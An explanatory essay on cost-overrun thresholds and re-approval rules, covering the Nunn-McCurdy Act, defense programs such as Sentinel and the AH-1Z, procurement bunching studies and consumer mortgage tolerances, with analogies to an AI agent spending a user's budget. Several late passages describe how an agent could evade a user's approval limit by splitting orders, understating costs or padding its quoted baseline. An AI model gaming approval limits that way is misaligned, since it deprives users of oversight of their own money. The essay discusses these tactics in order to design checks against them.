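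Certification after a critical breach has become slower. In 1983 it had to come within 97 days of the end of the quarter in which the breach occurred: seven for the manager's report, 30 for the notice to Congress and 60 for the Secretary. The Congressional Research Service calculated that by 2016 it could take 195 days. The department could wait to report the breach in the next quarter's Selected Acquisition Report, which meant about 90 days for that quarter to end, 45 more to file the report and 60 to certify. The total rose to 225 days if the report had to follow the President's budget. Counting from the day the manager first had good reason to suspect a breach, the maximum was 255 or 285 days. Some analysts complained that the process often spanned two budget cycles, so Congress might vote on a program's next budget before learning whether the Secretary still wanted the program.

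### How Congress repaired the rule

The original Act measured growth from the previous year's report in most cases. A program's cost could therefore grow by 14% a year, nearly doubling in five years, without a breach. In 1994 Congress tied the baseline to the program's major milestones instead, but the department could still avoid a breach by resetting the baseline.

The 2006 amendment closed most of that gap by also measuring cost growth against the original baseline. If a program starts at $100 million per unit and grows by 14% three times, with a new current baseline after each increase, its unit cost rises to $114 million, then $130 million, then $148 million. No single increase reaches 15% of the current baseline, but the third takes the program well past 30% growth over the original. According to the department, 11 programs that had not been in breach before the change had significant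 breaches under the new rule, although their costs had not changed.

The department can still revise even the original baseline after a critical breach, so the programs with the worst growth restart from zero on both measures. This can be justified, because a program 60% over its first estimate would otherwise be in permanent breach, and breaches would no longer be informative. But readers of later reports need to know that the "original" figure may not be the program's first estimate.

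The Act had always required a certification after cost growth of 25%, with funds frozen if the department did not send one. In 2009 Congress made termination the presumed outcome, because members were concerned that the department was not terminating programs with chronic cost growth or telling them what caused it. The 2009 law also required the root-cause analysis, added the finding about priority over other programs, and introduced the loss of milestone approval.

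The quantity exception of 2012 dealt with false alarms. The clearest example is the Small Diameter Bomb, a guided bomb for aircraft. The Air Force planned to buy 24,000 of the first version but cut the order to 12,600 after revising its estimate of how many it would use. The price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, yet the program unit cost rose by 17%, a significant breach, because fixed costs such as development were spread over fewer bombs. The Congressional Research Service doesn't give the fixed costs, but about $166 million would produce the 17% rise, and the lower rows of this table are based on that figure.

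| | Original plan | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Number of bombs | 24,000 | 12,600 |
| Price of each bomb | $24,000 | $23,000 |
| Fixed costs per bomb | $6,900 | $13,200 |
| Program unit cost | $30,900 | $36,200 |
| Total cost | $742 million | $456 million |

On these figures, the government spent almost $290 million less than it had planned and still breached a limit on cost growth. An agent with a tolerance on the price per item would breach it in the same way if a user halved an order of chairs. The delivery charge, spread over fewer chairs, would raise the cost of each one even though the total bill fell.

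Under the exception, a program with a critical breach can keep its milestone approval if two conditions hold. First, its unit cost would have grown by no more than 5% over the current baseline or 10% over the original if the quantity had not changed. Second, the department did not change the quantity because of rising costs, delays or trouble meeting the requirements. Programs in difficulty often buy fewer units, so without the second condition the exception would excuse the programs that Congress wanted to catch. The bomb would apparently have met both conditions, but its breach was only significant, so it did not need the exception.

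Program averages can also hide cost growth in individual units. By 2016, the procurement costs of the first two Ford-class aircraft carriers had grown 22.9% and 24.0% from the 2008 budget. Neither caused a breach, because each ship was part of a larger program that stayed within its limits. The carriers cost more than $11.5 billion each on average, which is more than many whole programs cost.

### Breaches and terminations

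The Defense Department's list for 2007 to mid-2015 has 37 breaches, 24 critical and 13 significant. It covers 31 programs, six of which appear twice. Seventeen of the breaches came during development and 20 during production, although most cost growth has historically occurred in development. The Congressional Research Service suggests this is because growth that begins in development may not reach the threshold until later, and because cuts in quantity tend to come during production. Notice of a breach often reached Congress after the department had spent most of the development money.

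Breaches became less frequent after 2010. The periods below overlap because the sources divide the years differently.

| Period | Breaches | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 to 2009 | About 74 | 5.7 |
| 2007 to 2010 | 25 | 6.3 |
| 2011 to June 2015 | 12 | 2.7 |
| 2012 to 2021 | 24 | 2.4 |

The last row comes from the Congressional Research Service's 2025 paper, which reports 12 significant and 12 critical breaches in those ten years. Again, more than half occurred during production.

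Termination has been rare. The first program that officials could recall being terminated over a breach was the Navy Area Defense missile system, in December 2001, almost 20 years after the Act became law. The Army's Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter followed in 2008. After Congress introduced the presumption of termination in 2009, the department ended two more programs by 2016, the VH-71 presidential helicopter and a family of vehicle radios. Three of these four terminations resulted from the 24 critical breaches of 2007 to 2015, or one in eight.

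One in eight may be enough, since a weapon can be worth buying at its new price, and a review that confirms this is still useful. Under the p × L rule from the previous section, even a one-in-eight chance of a different decision would justify a review when billions of dollars are at stake. But L includes only money that the department can still save, and by the time a weapon is in production, much of the money has been spent. The Act would therefore be more useful if the same reviews happened earlier.

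### Why the counts do not measure restraint

Breaches fell after 2010, but few analysts credited the Nunn-McCurdy Act itself. The Congressional Research Service lists several possible explanations other than the tougher law of 2009: tighter budgets, better cost estimates, fewer new programs, the cancellation of troubled ones, a more professional workforce, and unusual continuity among the department's acquisition leaders. Some of these were partly due to the 2009 law, which also reformed cost estimating.

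Breach counts cannot be used to determine whether the Act worked, because it applied to every major program at once and left no comparison group. The rules also changed. The 2006 amendment immediately put programs in breach, and in 2012 a rocket program had a breach because Congress had just designated it as a major program. A fall in the number of programs would also reduce the count, even if each one were as likely to breach as before.

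Whether a program breaches also depends on its starting estimate. Gary Payton, an Air Force official responsible for space programs, said in 2006 that an understated cost leads to a low budget, then to low bids, and five to ten years later to a breach, when the real cost becomes clear. Such a program can breach even if it is managed well. A generous first estimate can prevent a breach without saving any money. Some programs have also altered their plans or figures to stay below a threshold.

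Finally, a count of breaches ignores how much costs grew. A program with 14% growth is left out, and one with 80% growth counts the same as one with 25%. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, examined 72 major programs with cost data. Of these, 46 reported increases, totaling $122 billion. Most of those increases presumably fell short of a breach.

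A better test would follow costs after a breach. It could compare later cost growth in the 11 programs that the 2006 amendment put in breach with growth in similar programs just under the new limits. The groups would be small, but the comparison would at least address the effect of the threshold.

### Which programs the Act covers now

Future counts will be even harder to compare with past ones, because Congress has raised the size at which a program becomes "major". The older definition covered programs with more than $525 million of research and development or $3.065 billion of procurement, in 2020 dollars. The U.S. Code now sets the research threshold at $1 billion in 2024 dollars, and GAO gives $4.5 billion as the threshold for procurement. Inflation explains part of the increase, since prices rose by about a fifth between 2020 and 2024. The old thresholds would be roughly $630 million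 and $3.7 billion in 2024 dollars.

In *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, a summary for the law firm Holland & Knight, Wilson (2025) attributes the higher limits for major programs to section 1804 of the act that President Trump signed on December 18, 2025. The consultancy HKA describes the same section as raising the limits for "major systems", a separate category with a lower cost threshold. Both accounts can be correct, since one section can amend several definitions. A program whose cost falls between the old and new limits is now outside the Nunn-McCurdy Act unless the Secretary designates it as major.

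Other expensive programs were already outside the Act. The Defense Department can use a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, for prototypes and equipment that it hopes to deliver within five years, and the law excludes these efforts from the definition of a major program whatever they cost. GAO reviewed 23 of the largest, worth at least $49 billion together. In December 2024, however, Congress ordered highly sensitive classified programs comparable in size to major programs to report cost growth at the same percentages and go through the same process after a critical breach.

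The Act also leaves out the cost of operating and maintaining a weapon, which analysts put at two thirds or more of its lifetime cost. A program can therefore keep its unit cost down by choosing a design that is cheap to build but expensive to run. In 2016 the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider similar reporting rules for operating costs. A House Armed Services Committee draft, apparently for the 2026 act, has a section on weapons already in service entitled "Submissions to Congress on Sustainment Reviews", but a heading in a draft is weak evidence that any duty to report operating-cost growth changed. According to Wilson, the final act moves sustainment planning earlier, which could help prevent overruns but does not set a threshold for reporting them.

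### Sentinel

The most prominent recent breach involves the LGM-35A Sentinel, the Air Force's replacement for the Minuteman III nuclear missile. The plan includes 659 missiles, new command systems and new launch facilities. The program entered full development in September 2020. In January 2024 the Air Force reported a critical breach in its program unit cost, and in July 2024 the Defense Department certified that it should continue. The department estimated the total cost at about $141 billion, 81% more than in 2020, and withdrew the program's Milestone B approval.

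Work did not stop. The law restricts new contracts and extensions of existing ones, but a contractor can carry on with work already under contract. GAO describes what the program did while it prepared a new plan:

- It reduced its list of critical technologies from 18 to 15, of which four were mature.
- It changed its flight tests. The first flight was to leave from a silo in March 2028, but the first five will now leave from a pad above ground, beginning in 2027. The first launch from a silo should follow in the third quarter of fiscal 2030.
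- It turned its software team to defining requirements. The amount of written code has hardly changed since late 2024, and about 18% of the total is complete.
- It worked on a full-scale prototype of the silo and a trial of methods for laying fiber-optic cable.

Ground tests also revealed problems in several missile components that may require design changes. According to GAO's July 2026 report, officials aimed to restart full development in December 2026 and field the missile in the early 2030s.

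The new approval would then come almost three years after the breach. The Defense Department decided within six months that Sentinel should continue, but it relied on estimates that GAO still could not call reliable two years later. The department will know the cost with more confidence only when it makes the milestone decision. Stopping will be harder by then, because the program will have done three more years of work and the missile it is meant to replace will have aged as much.

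Still, halting everything would probably have been a mistake. The department needs designs and test results to produce a better estimate, and it can get them only by letting engineers work. Similarly, an agent waiting for the user's answer could look up prices and compare hotels, but not make a booking it can't cancel.

The new approval will set a new baseline. If that baseline matches the July 2024 estimate and the number of missiles stays the same, Sentinel's cost could rise by almost another 15% without a breach, to more than twice the 2020 figure.

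### Is this re-approval?

Inside the Defense Department, a critical breach triggers re-approval. The program loses an earlier approval, and a senior official must make a fresh decision before it can make new commitments. The decision also moves up from the program manager and the military service to the Secretary, much as an exception moves up a level in PRINCE2.

Between the department and Congress, the Act's process is closer to notification than to re-approval. Congress funds the program, but the department certifies it, and the certification does not need Congress's approval. Congress can cut the program's funds in the next budget, but it could do that without the Act. If it does nothing, the program continues. The strongest check from outside the program is on the cost estimate, and even that comes from a separate office within the department.

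NASA works under a stricter rule. Section 30104 of title 51 of the U.S. Code covers the agency's large development programs. NASA must report to Congress if a program's development cost grows by 15%, much as the Nunn-McCurdy Act requires for weapons programs. If the cost will exceed the baseline by more than 30%, NASA must stop spending on the program 18 months after the report, except to end it, unless Congress has passed a law authorizing it to continue. A certified weapons program needs no such law to continue.

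The NASA rule requires re-approval by the body that provides the money, but it has limits of its own. A program can keep spending for eighteen months without re-approval, which is a long time, and an appropriation for the program counts as authorization. Members of Congress may thus renew a telescope by voting for a spending bill that contains thousands of other items. Someone who clicks "accept" on a long list of changes consents in a similar way to the one change that matters.

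For an agent, the two rules differ in who must answer and what happens if nobody does. If a travel agent's software went 50% over a user's budget, the developer's own system certified that the trip was still essential, and the user received a notice, few people would say that the user had consented again. Under a rule modeled on NASA's, the agent would have to stop unless the user said yes.

### A report or a control?

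The argument for keeping the Act as a reporting tool is that it works fairly well as one. Congress learns which programs' costs have grown past a known limit, and after a critical breach it receives an analysis of the cause that it might not otherwise get. The department's cost office can also correct a program's own account. In 2010 the department reported a significant breach in a program to destroy chemical weapons, and the cost office found that it was critical. None of this requires members of Congress to judge whether a missile needs a different guidance system, which the department has far more staff to assess.

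Some of the reports from 2012 to 2022 gave a technical explanation of the breach, while others, according to the Congressional Research Service, simply attributed it to cost growth. The department did not issue a comprehensive set of Selected Acquisition Reports for fiscal 2024, so GAO had to rely partly on reports from December 2023 for its 2026 assessment.

Those who want the Act to serve as a control reply that information alone has changed little. One analyst called for a "Nunn-McCurdy on steroids" that would punish failed programs. Congress moved partway toward this in 2009, when it made termination the default and took away milestone approvals. The default can matter even if the Secretary nearly always overrides it, because someone has to explain in writing why the program should survive and which other programs will lose funding to pay for it. But terminations are rare, which suggests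 that the department can usually make the case for continuing a program, and it has an interest in doing so.

A harsher penalty would weaken the Act's reporting. A manager who expects a breach to end the program has more reason to delay the forecast or reshape the plan, so Congress could learn less. Congress also seems unlikely to welcome early news of an overrun of several billion dollars, as PRINCE2 asks project boards to do. An independent estimate therefore matters more when a breach can stop a program than when it only has to be reported.

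Several proposals would improve the Act without making it harsher. One is for Congress to treat each aircraft carrier as a subprogram with its own limits, so that the average doesn't hide one ship's cost growth. Congress has already copied the Act's 15% and 25% thresholds for major intelligence systems. In 2015 the House passed a bill with cost growth limits of 15% and 20% for the Department of Homeland Security, and delay limits of 180 and 365 days.

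An earlier warning to Congress might be the most useful change. Some analysts want the Defense Department to notify Congress as soon as a manager's unit cost report or a contractor's performance report shows a breach. The department objects that early signs can be wrong, and that its leaders may still be able to cut costs or reduce the scope. Both positions are reasonable, and the department could accommodate both by sending Congress a provisional notice at once and making the formal determination, which has heavier consequences, later.

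## How people behave near a threshold

A manager who sees a breach coming can cut costs, report it, or change the figures so that no breach appears. Where the figures are easy to change, a fixed limit can do harm, because the approver takes silence to mean that the work is going to plan.

### The AH-1Z helicopter

In 2008 the program that buys AH-1Z attack helicopters for the US Marine Corps cut a planned purchase from 105 to 58 helicopters. According to a trade newsletter cited by the Congressional Research Service, the program manager said the cut was "to avoid a critical Nunn-McCurdy breach".

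A smaller order normally raises the cost per unit, as it did for the Small Diameter Bomb and the Air Force's MH-139 helicopter. According to Defense News' *Grey Wolf helicopter cuts lead to cost overrun breach* (2024), tight budgets led the Air Force to cut its MH-139 order from 80 to 42, which caused a critical breach. The cut reduced the procurement budget from $2.55 billion to $1.42 billion but raised the procurement cost of each helicopter by 14.2%, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Slashes Plans for MH-139 Helicopter Fleet Size, Locations*. That is just under the 15% limit, so the critical breach was presumably in the other unit-cost measure, which includes development. A program can also improve its unit-cost figures by spending more. Breaking Defense reported that a larger order the Air Force later planned for fiscal 2026 would bring the MH-139's unit cost back below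 the critical threshold.

The AH-1Z cut had the opposite effect because it applied only to helicopters built from scratch. Defense Industry Daily's *Snakes and Rotors* describes a plan for 226 AH-1Zs, 58 of them new and 168 rebuilt from older helicopters. The program apparently replaced some new helicopters with rebuilt ones rather than shrinking the fleet. If rebuilding is cheaper, the average cost falls even though neither price has changed.

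Suppose a new AH-1Z cost $30 million and every other helicopter in the program, including the UH-1Y transport model, cost $20 million. If 105 of the 349 planned helicopters were new AH-1Zs, the average cost would be $23.0 million. With 58, it would be $21.7 million, about 6% less. The reverse happened in the Army's Apache program, which was designed around rebuilt helicopters. According to the Department of Defense (2021), adding new ones at a much higher unit cost was the main cause of a breach in 2009.

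The Marine Corps program still reported 19% growth in December 2008, a significant breach but not a critical one. With the invented prices above, reversing the swap would have raised that figure to 26%, so a change of this size could have kept the breach from being critical. Program officials cited materials, labor, government-supplied equipment and one-time engineering work as the causes. A defense official quoted in *A Breach in Name Only* (2009) called the breach "a paperwork drill", and military sources attributed it to the larger number of helicopters the Marines now wanted. A larger order does not explain the breach, because it raises the total cost and the Act measures the cost of each unit.

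The swap did not last. The Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* (2010) still lists 58 new AH-1Zs and 131 rebuilt ones. But the figures in the *SAR* (2019) imply that the Marines eventually bought 152 new helicopters, more than the 105 they had given up, and had only 37 rebuilt. According to Defense Industry Daily, heavy wartime use had worn out the older helicopters and made them more expensive to rebuild.

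### Global Hawk and the Ford-class carriers

In April 2005 the Air Force told Congress that the procurement unit cost of Global Hawk, an unmanned surveillance aircraft, had grown by 18%. GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2005) put the growth at 31%. The Air Force's figure left out $400.6 million for sensors, communications equipment and other items to be installed after the aircraft left the production line. The program's own budget documents had included these costs, but after the documents reached the Pentagon, officials there reclassified the costs as modifications, which the department customarily excluded from the calculation.

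The department accepted part of GAO's criticism, agreeing that ten signals intelligence sensors and one radar sensor had been in the approved baseline and belonged in the figure. The table's fourth row combines the department's corrected figure with $108 million that GAO identified for communicating with ground forces.

| Costs included | Cost per aircraft | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline of December 2002 | $57.0 million | |
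| As the Air Force reported | $67.0 million | 18% |
| Plus the sensors the department accepted | $69.8 million | 22.5% |
| Plus communications equipment | $71.9 million | 26% |
| Plus all other modifications | $74.8 million | 31% |

The critical threshold was 25%, so the communications equipment alone would have required the Secretary of Defense to certify the program. GAO did not accuse anyone of moving costs to avoid this. The department said it had moved the sensors to reduce the overlap between development and production, which GAO had recommended earlier. A reader could not have told from the 18% figure whether custom, convenience or evasion had produced it. By December 2005 the Air Force planned to notify Congress that growth had passed 25%.

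Cost growth on the Ford-class aircraft carriers disappeared into a program average without anyone having to move costs. If the cost of one of four equally expensive ships grows by 24% and the others stay on budget, the average grows by only 6%. Since 2009, Congress has allowed separate limits for parts of a program, but only where the items differ significantly in form and function, which two carriers of the same class hardly do.

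### Thousands of contracts below a limit

These cases are known because auditors or reporters noticed them, so they cannot show how common such behavior is. Economists have studied that question using large numbers of public contracts. If officials adjust figures to stay under a limit, there should be more contracts than expected just below it and fewer than expected just above, a pattern economists call bunching.

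In *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, Palguta and Pertold (2017) studied a Czech reform of July 2006. Before the reform, public bodies had to buy through auctions open to outside firms. Afterwards, they could instead invite at least five firms of their choice if they expected a contract to cost less than a set amount. For construction, the limit was 20 million Czech crowns, about $1 million. Officials estimated the value themselves, and bids could exceed the estimate, so a low estimate did not guarantee a low price.

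An earlier version of the paper, Palguta (2016), describes the method in detail. The data cover more than 45,000 procurements from 2005 to 2010, worth about $52 billion. For construction, the two economists counted contracts in bars 250,000 crowns wide and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the three bars just below the limit. The curve estimates how many contracts those bars would hold if the limit had no effect. They reported the excess as 935% of the height of an average bar for construction, 303% for services and 200% for goods. These percentages are easy to misread because they compare the excess in three bars with the height of one. The table converts them into numbers of contracts, assuming a three-bar window for all types.

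| Type of contract | Expected just below the limit | Excess | Actual ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | About 186 | 581 | 4.1 |
| Services | About 497 | 501 | 2.0 |
| Goods | About 424 | 282 | 1.7 |

The excess totaled 1,364 contracts, or 11% of those awarded through the new procedure. Officials may have found it harder to understate the value of goods because anyone can look up the price of a computer, while few people know what a consulting project or a bridge repair should cost.

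Some of the excess may be innocent, because people like round numbers such as 20 million. Palguta and Pertold therefore also compared the figures with those from before the reform, when 20 million had no legal significance. This reduced the estimates, but bunching remained. This comparison is the better test, and it leaves little doubt that people were responding to the limit.

Other studies have found similar patterns. In *Procurement with Manipulation*, Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues found substantial manipulation just below the limits for Italian public works, but only in administrations led by appointed rather than elected officials. The same limit may therefore not work equally well in every office. In *Discretion and political favoritism*, Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025) studied later changes to the Czech limits, in 2012 and 2016, and again found a concentration of contracts.

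### Whether avoiding the limit raised prices

Bunching shows that officials wanted to avoid open auctions, but their reasons could be good or bad. Palguta and Pertold (2015), in *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement*, distinguish three reasons. Officials may want to save the organization time and paperwork, which could benefit the public. They may want to save themselves effort, which may leave the organization with a worse supplier. Or they may want a particular firm to win and expect something in return.

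The Czech data point toward the third motive for at least some contracts. Czech law then let companies issue shares that belonged to whoever held the paper, so nobody could trace the owners. Among the manipulated contracts, firms with such shares were about three times as likely to win. Just below the limits, they also charged more, relative to the estimated value, than firms with traceable owners.

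The price result is less certain than the bunching. If officials lowered the estimate more for a favored firm, the price would look high against the estimate even if the firm charged the normal amount. The data also don't cover the quality of the work, later contract changes or administrative savings, so Palguta and Pertold could not determine whether the public lost overall.

Szucs (2024), in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, examined prices more directly, using a Hungarian reform that let public bodies avoid open auctions for smaller contracts. Agencies there also set contract values to stay under the limit. Szucs used the timing of the reform to separate this sorting from the effect of discretion itself, and found that discretion raised prices and led agencies to choose less productive firms.

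### When looser approval helped

A field experiment in Pakistan gave the opposite result. Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat (2021), in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, worked with the government of Punjab and 600 procurement officers who bought routine supplies for public offices. Normally, a government monitor had to approve the paperwork before a supplier was paid. The researchers randomly assigned officers to receive more autonomy, performance bonuses, both, or neither (the control group). The added autonomy included cash that officers could spend without prior approval and a fixed list of the documents a monitor could demand.

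Autonomy alone reduced prices by 9% without reducing quality. The effect was larger where the monitor tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect on average but helped where the monitor did not cause delays. A slow approver may make purchases more expensive, perhaps because suppliers charge more when they expect to wait for payment, and an officer who cannot control the delay may have little chance to earn a bonus.

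Random assignment makes this stronger evidence about prices than any of the bunching studies. But the experiment changed who controlled the paperwork and did not test a numerical limit. It also involved standard items, the kind of purchase where the Czech officials manipulated least. Monitors can more easily catch a high price for printer paper than for a road, so the result may not carry over to large construction contracts.

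The two bodies of evidence are compatible if the usefulness of approval depends on the approver. Removing an honest, prompt check on officials who favor certain firms is likely to raise prices, but removing a slow check on officials who mostly want to do their jobs can lower them. For an agent, this suggests a wider tolerance when the user takes a day to answer and the purchase is standard and refundable, and a narrower one when nobody can easily check the price and the agent has something to gain from spending more.

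### Four ways around a limit and what it costs to close them

One way to stay below a threshold is to split the work. If a user wants to approve any purchase over £100, an agent could buy £180 of office chairs in two orders of £90. It might do so without meaning to avoid approval, because two shops each have one chair. The remedy is to apply the limit to the whole task. Czech law requires this for procurement, where officials must estimate the value of an entire project even if several firms will share it. But somebody then has to decide which purchases belong together. If the rule adds up everything the agent buys for an office in a year, the agent will soon need approval even for small purchases such as pencils.

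Changing the unit of measurement is harder to spot, because every figure can be correct. The AH-1Z program changed the mix of helicopters within an average, and the Ford-class figures combined expensive ships with others. One remedy for a changing mix is to calculate the average using the original mix. In the example above, the average would then have stayed at $23.0 million after the swap. The Act's quantity exception already relies on a similar calculation, which the Secretary of Defense makes and reports to Congress. But a fixed mix also hides real savings. If rebuilt helicopters are just as good, buying more of them is sensible, so the approver should see both averages.

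The remedy for pooled totals is a separate limit for each large part. The Project On Government Oversight, in *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, proposes letting the Secretary of Defense treat individual units, such as ships, as subprograms with their own reports. Adding limits also produces more false alarms. If each of ten parts has a 5% chance of exceeding its limit through ordinary variation, and the parts vary independently, there is a 40% chance that at least one will exceed its limit. It would make sense to give each part a wider limit than the whole.

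A manager can also move a program outside the rule's scope. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Small Diameter Bomb escaped its significant breach this way, after Ashton Carter, a senior Pentagon official, moved the program to a lower category that the Act did not cover. There was a good case for sparing that program, but the person whose department must report a breach should probably not also decide whether the rule applies.

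The third way is to understate the expected cost, by leaving items out or predicting that the remaining work will be cheap. Global Hawk's figures were low because they left items out, whatever the motive, and the Czech officials could do either. A written definition of which costs count would have settled most of the Global Hawk dispute. GAO's test was whether the aircraft needed an item to achieve the capability that the department had approved. The equivalent for an agent would be to count delivery, taxes and booking fees if the user can't get the approved result without paying them. An independent estimate is a stronger remedy, but it takes time and money, and for a £400 trip it could cost more than the overrun.

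An easier check is to compare forecasts with final bills. Suppose a user allows a 10% overrun, and an agent's forecasts are often 9% over but almost never 11%. The agent may have looked for a cheaper hotel to stay within the limit. If the final bills are also 9% over, the limit is saving the user money. If they average 15% over, the forecasts are too low. However, this check needs many completed tasks and finds the problem only after the user has paid.

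Padding the baseline happens earlier than all of these, when the user first approves the plan. If an agent expects a trip to cost £400 but quotes £460, a 5% tolerance lets it spend £483 without asking, which is 21% more than it expected. Comparing the quote with similar past trips would expose most padding, but this delays the first approval, and an unusual task may have nothing to compare it with. A user could also ask for the expected cost and the allowance for surprises separately, which takes almost no effort but relies on the agent being honest.

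Defense programs more often understate their first estimates, the problem that Gary Payton of the Air Force described. Congress hoped that the 2006 amendment would encourage more realistic estimates, but a manager who fears a breach could also inflate the estimate.

Resetting a baseline later has much the same effect as padding it at the start. The program that includes the AH-1Z grew from $3.54 billion for 284 helicopters in 1996 to $11.52 billion for 353 in 2008, according to GAO figures reproduced by Defense Industry Daily. The cost per helicopter had risen to more than two and a half times the first estimate. Yet the department's report for December 2010 shows no breach over either the current or the original baseline, probably because programs already more than 50% over their original baseline in January 2006 could replace it with their current one. Since 2007, department policy has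 barred managers from revising the current baseline to avoid a breach. A simpler safeguard is to print the first approved figure on every report, though an approver who sees an old overrun every time may stop paying attention to it.

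## Consumer rules that require fresh consent at a set number

The approvers discussed so far have mostly been managers and officials, but consumer law also sets tolerances for individuals when a business wants to charge more than it first quoted. These consumers are in much the same position as an agent's user, since they approve one deal at a time and usually know less than the other side about what it should cost.

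### Notice, a right to leave, renewed consent and a price cap

Suppose the conference trip rises from £400 to £440, which is past the limit. The law could attach any of four consequences to that:

- Notice: the agent tells the user the new price and goes ahead unless the user objects.
- A right to leave: the user may cancel without paying a fee.
- Renewed consent: the agent books nothing until the user agrees to £440.
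- A price cap: the user pays no more than the limit, and the seller or the agent's developer bears the rest.

The rules differ in practice when the user doesn't answer. If the rule requires only a notice, failing to answer costs the user £40. A cap requires no answer. Only a renewed-consent rule requires re-approval in the full sense, because the booking stops if the user doesn't answer.

| Rule | What it measures | Number | Who sets it | What follows |
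|---|---|---|---|---|
| US mortgages: loan rate | Gap between the disclosed and actual annual percentage rate | 1/8 of a percentage point, or 1/4 for irregular loans | Congress and the regulator | Notice, and a new three-day wait before signing |
| US mortgages: closing costs | Rise over the estimate | 0%, 10% or no fixed limit, depending on the charge | The regulator | Price cap |
| US preauthorized transfers | Change from the last payment or the authorized amount | Any change, or a range the customer accepts | The regulator sets the default; the business offers the range | Notice ten days ahead |
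| EU package travel | Rise in the total price | 8% | EU legislators | Right to leave without a fee |
| EU electronic payments | Change of amount or payee | Zero | The European Commission | Renewed consent |
| California car repair | Charge above the estimate | Zero | The state legislature | Renewed consent |

### An eighth of a percentage point

The annual percentage rate, or APR, expresses the cost of a loan, including certain fees, as a yearly rate. A US home lender must disclose it in a Loan Estimate soon after the application, and again in a Closing Disclosure at least three business days before the borrower signs.

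The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the mortgage disclosure rules and publishes an official commentary with them. The commentary in its *§ 1026.19 Certain mortgage and variable-rate transactions* describes a borrower who receives a Closing Disclosure on Monday showing an APR of 7.00% and is due to sign on Thursday. If the APR turns out to be 7.10%, the lender must correct the figure by Thursday, but the signing can go ahead. If it is 7.15%, the lender must delay the signing until the borrower has had the correction for three business days.

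The tolerance comes from eCFR's *§ 1026.22 Determination of annual percentage rate*, which treats an APR as accurate if it is within an eighth of a percentage point of the true rate, above or below. The tolerance is a quarter of a point for loans with irregular payments or several advances. For mortgages, an APR that is too high because the finance charge was overstated can also count as accurate, so a drop in the APR often does not restart the waiting period.

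Raising the interest rate on a 30-year, $300,000 loan by an eighth of a point, from 7% to 7.125%, adds about $25 to the monthly payment and $9,100 to the total. On a $30,000 loan, it adds a tenth as much. A single threshold therefore cannot suit both loans, as the p × L rule would predict.

The tolerance of an eighth of a percentage point began as an allowance for rounding. Lenders used to round the APR to the nearest quarter of a point, which can produce an error of at most an eighth. In 1979 the Federal Reserve Board's *Truth in Lending; Calculation and Disclosure of Annual Percentage Rates* replaced rounding with a tolerance of an eighth in either direction, and the statute, as reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 1606*, accepts either method. Thirty years later the Board put into effect a rule requiring corrected disclosures and a waiting period when the APR changed by more than the tolerance.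 Nobody seems to have asked whether an eighth of a point is the change at which borrowers would reconsider.

Two other changes restart the wait regardless of their effect on the APR: a switch to a different loan product, such as from a fixed rate to an adjustable one, and a new penalty for repaying early. Removing a penalty does not restart the wait.

The baseline can also move. Under a comment that now covers only reverse mortgages (loans that older homeowners take against their homes), the lender compares the final APR with the most recent disclosure, not the first. If the first disclosure showed 7.00% and corrected disclosures showed 7.15%, a final APR of 7.25% requires no new wait. Read literally, the comment would let a lender avoid the wait by making a series of small corrections. The original Nunn-McCurdy Act had the same weakness.

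The wait gives the borrower time to read the new figures and decide whether to sign, but does not itself require consent to them. By then, a buyer who has given up a lease and paid a deposit could lose more by refusing than by accepting a slightly worse loan. A borrower can waive the wait only for a genuine personal financial emergency, such as an imminent foreclosure sale, and must describe it in a signed statement. The rule forbids printed forms for this, presumably because lenders would include one with every loan's paperwork.

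### A 10% limit that nobody has to answer

A separate part of the mortgage rule limits what the borrower pays at closing. It sets zero tolerance for transfer taxes and for fees charged by the lender, its affiliates, the mortgage broker, or an outside firm that the borrower had to use, which means none of these may rise above the estimate.

The tolerance is generally wider for charges over which the lender has less control. A 10% tolerance applies to outside services if the lender let the borrower shop around but the borrower chose a firm from the lender's list or didn't choose one. It also covers fees for recording documents with the local government. Insurance premiums, property taxes, prepaid interest and fees from firms the borrower found independently have no fixed limit, but the lender must base its estimates on the best information reasonably available.

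The 10% applies to the total, so a $300 fee can rise to $400 if all the charges in the group, estimated at $1,000, come to no more than $1,100. If nobody performs one of the services, its estimate is removed from the baseline. If the $1,000 included $100 for a pest inspection that never took place, the limit falls to $990, or 110% of $900. The lender cannot use the unspent $100 to cover increases elsewhere, although most project budgets would allow it.

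The CFPB also restricts when a lender may replace the baseline. In one of its examples, new information raises the cost of a pest inspection by 5% of the group's total, and three weeks later another discovery raises title fees by 6% of that total. Neither increase exceeds 10%, but together they make 11%, so the lender may send a revised estimate within three business days and use it as the new baseline. With only one such increase, the lender could still send updated figures to keep the borrower informed, but the original estimate would remain the baseline. PRINCE2's exception plan, by contrast, reports a change and resets the baseline at the same time.

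A lender can't reset the baseline just because its estimate was too low. It needs a reason on the rule's list, such as a natural disaster, inaccurate information from the borrower, or a change the borrower requested, and it can raise a charge only by the amount that the reason explains. For example, a property that the borrower described as an ordinary house may turn out to be a farm, which costs $400 to appraise instead of $200. The lender needs no such reason if the borrower takes more than ten business days to accept and the lender hasn't promised to hold the estimate for longer. It can then raise a $500 underwriting fee to $700 without explanation. An agent's plan could expire in a similar way, since a hotel holds a quoted price only for a limited time.

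If the lender exceeds the limit, it can comply by refunding the excess within 60 days of closing. The borrower doesn't have to read a report or make a decision, so the cap avoids the weakness that the Queensland participants saw in project boards. But a cap works only if somebody else can bear the cost, as a lender can with its own fees. An agent can't make a hotel absorb a price rise, though the agent's developer could accept a cap on its own commission.

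### A range the customer chooses

When a utility or lender takes regular payments from a customer's bank account, eCFR's *§ 1005.10 Preauthorized transfers*, in US Regulation E, requires ten days' written notice before any payment that differs from the last one or from the authorized amount. The business must tell customers about this right, but may offer them notice only when a payment falls outside a stated range, or only when it differs from the last one by more than an agreed amount.

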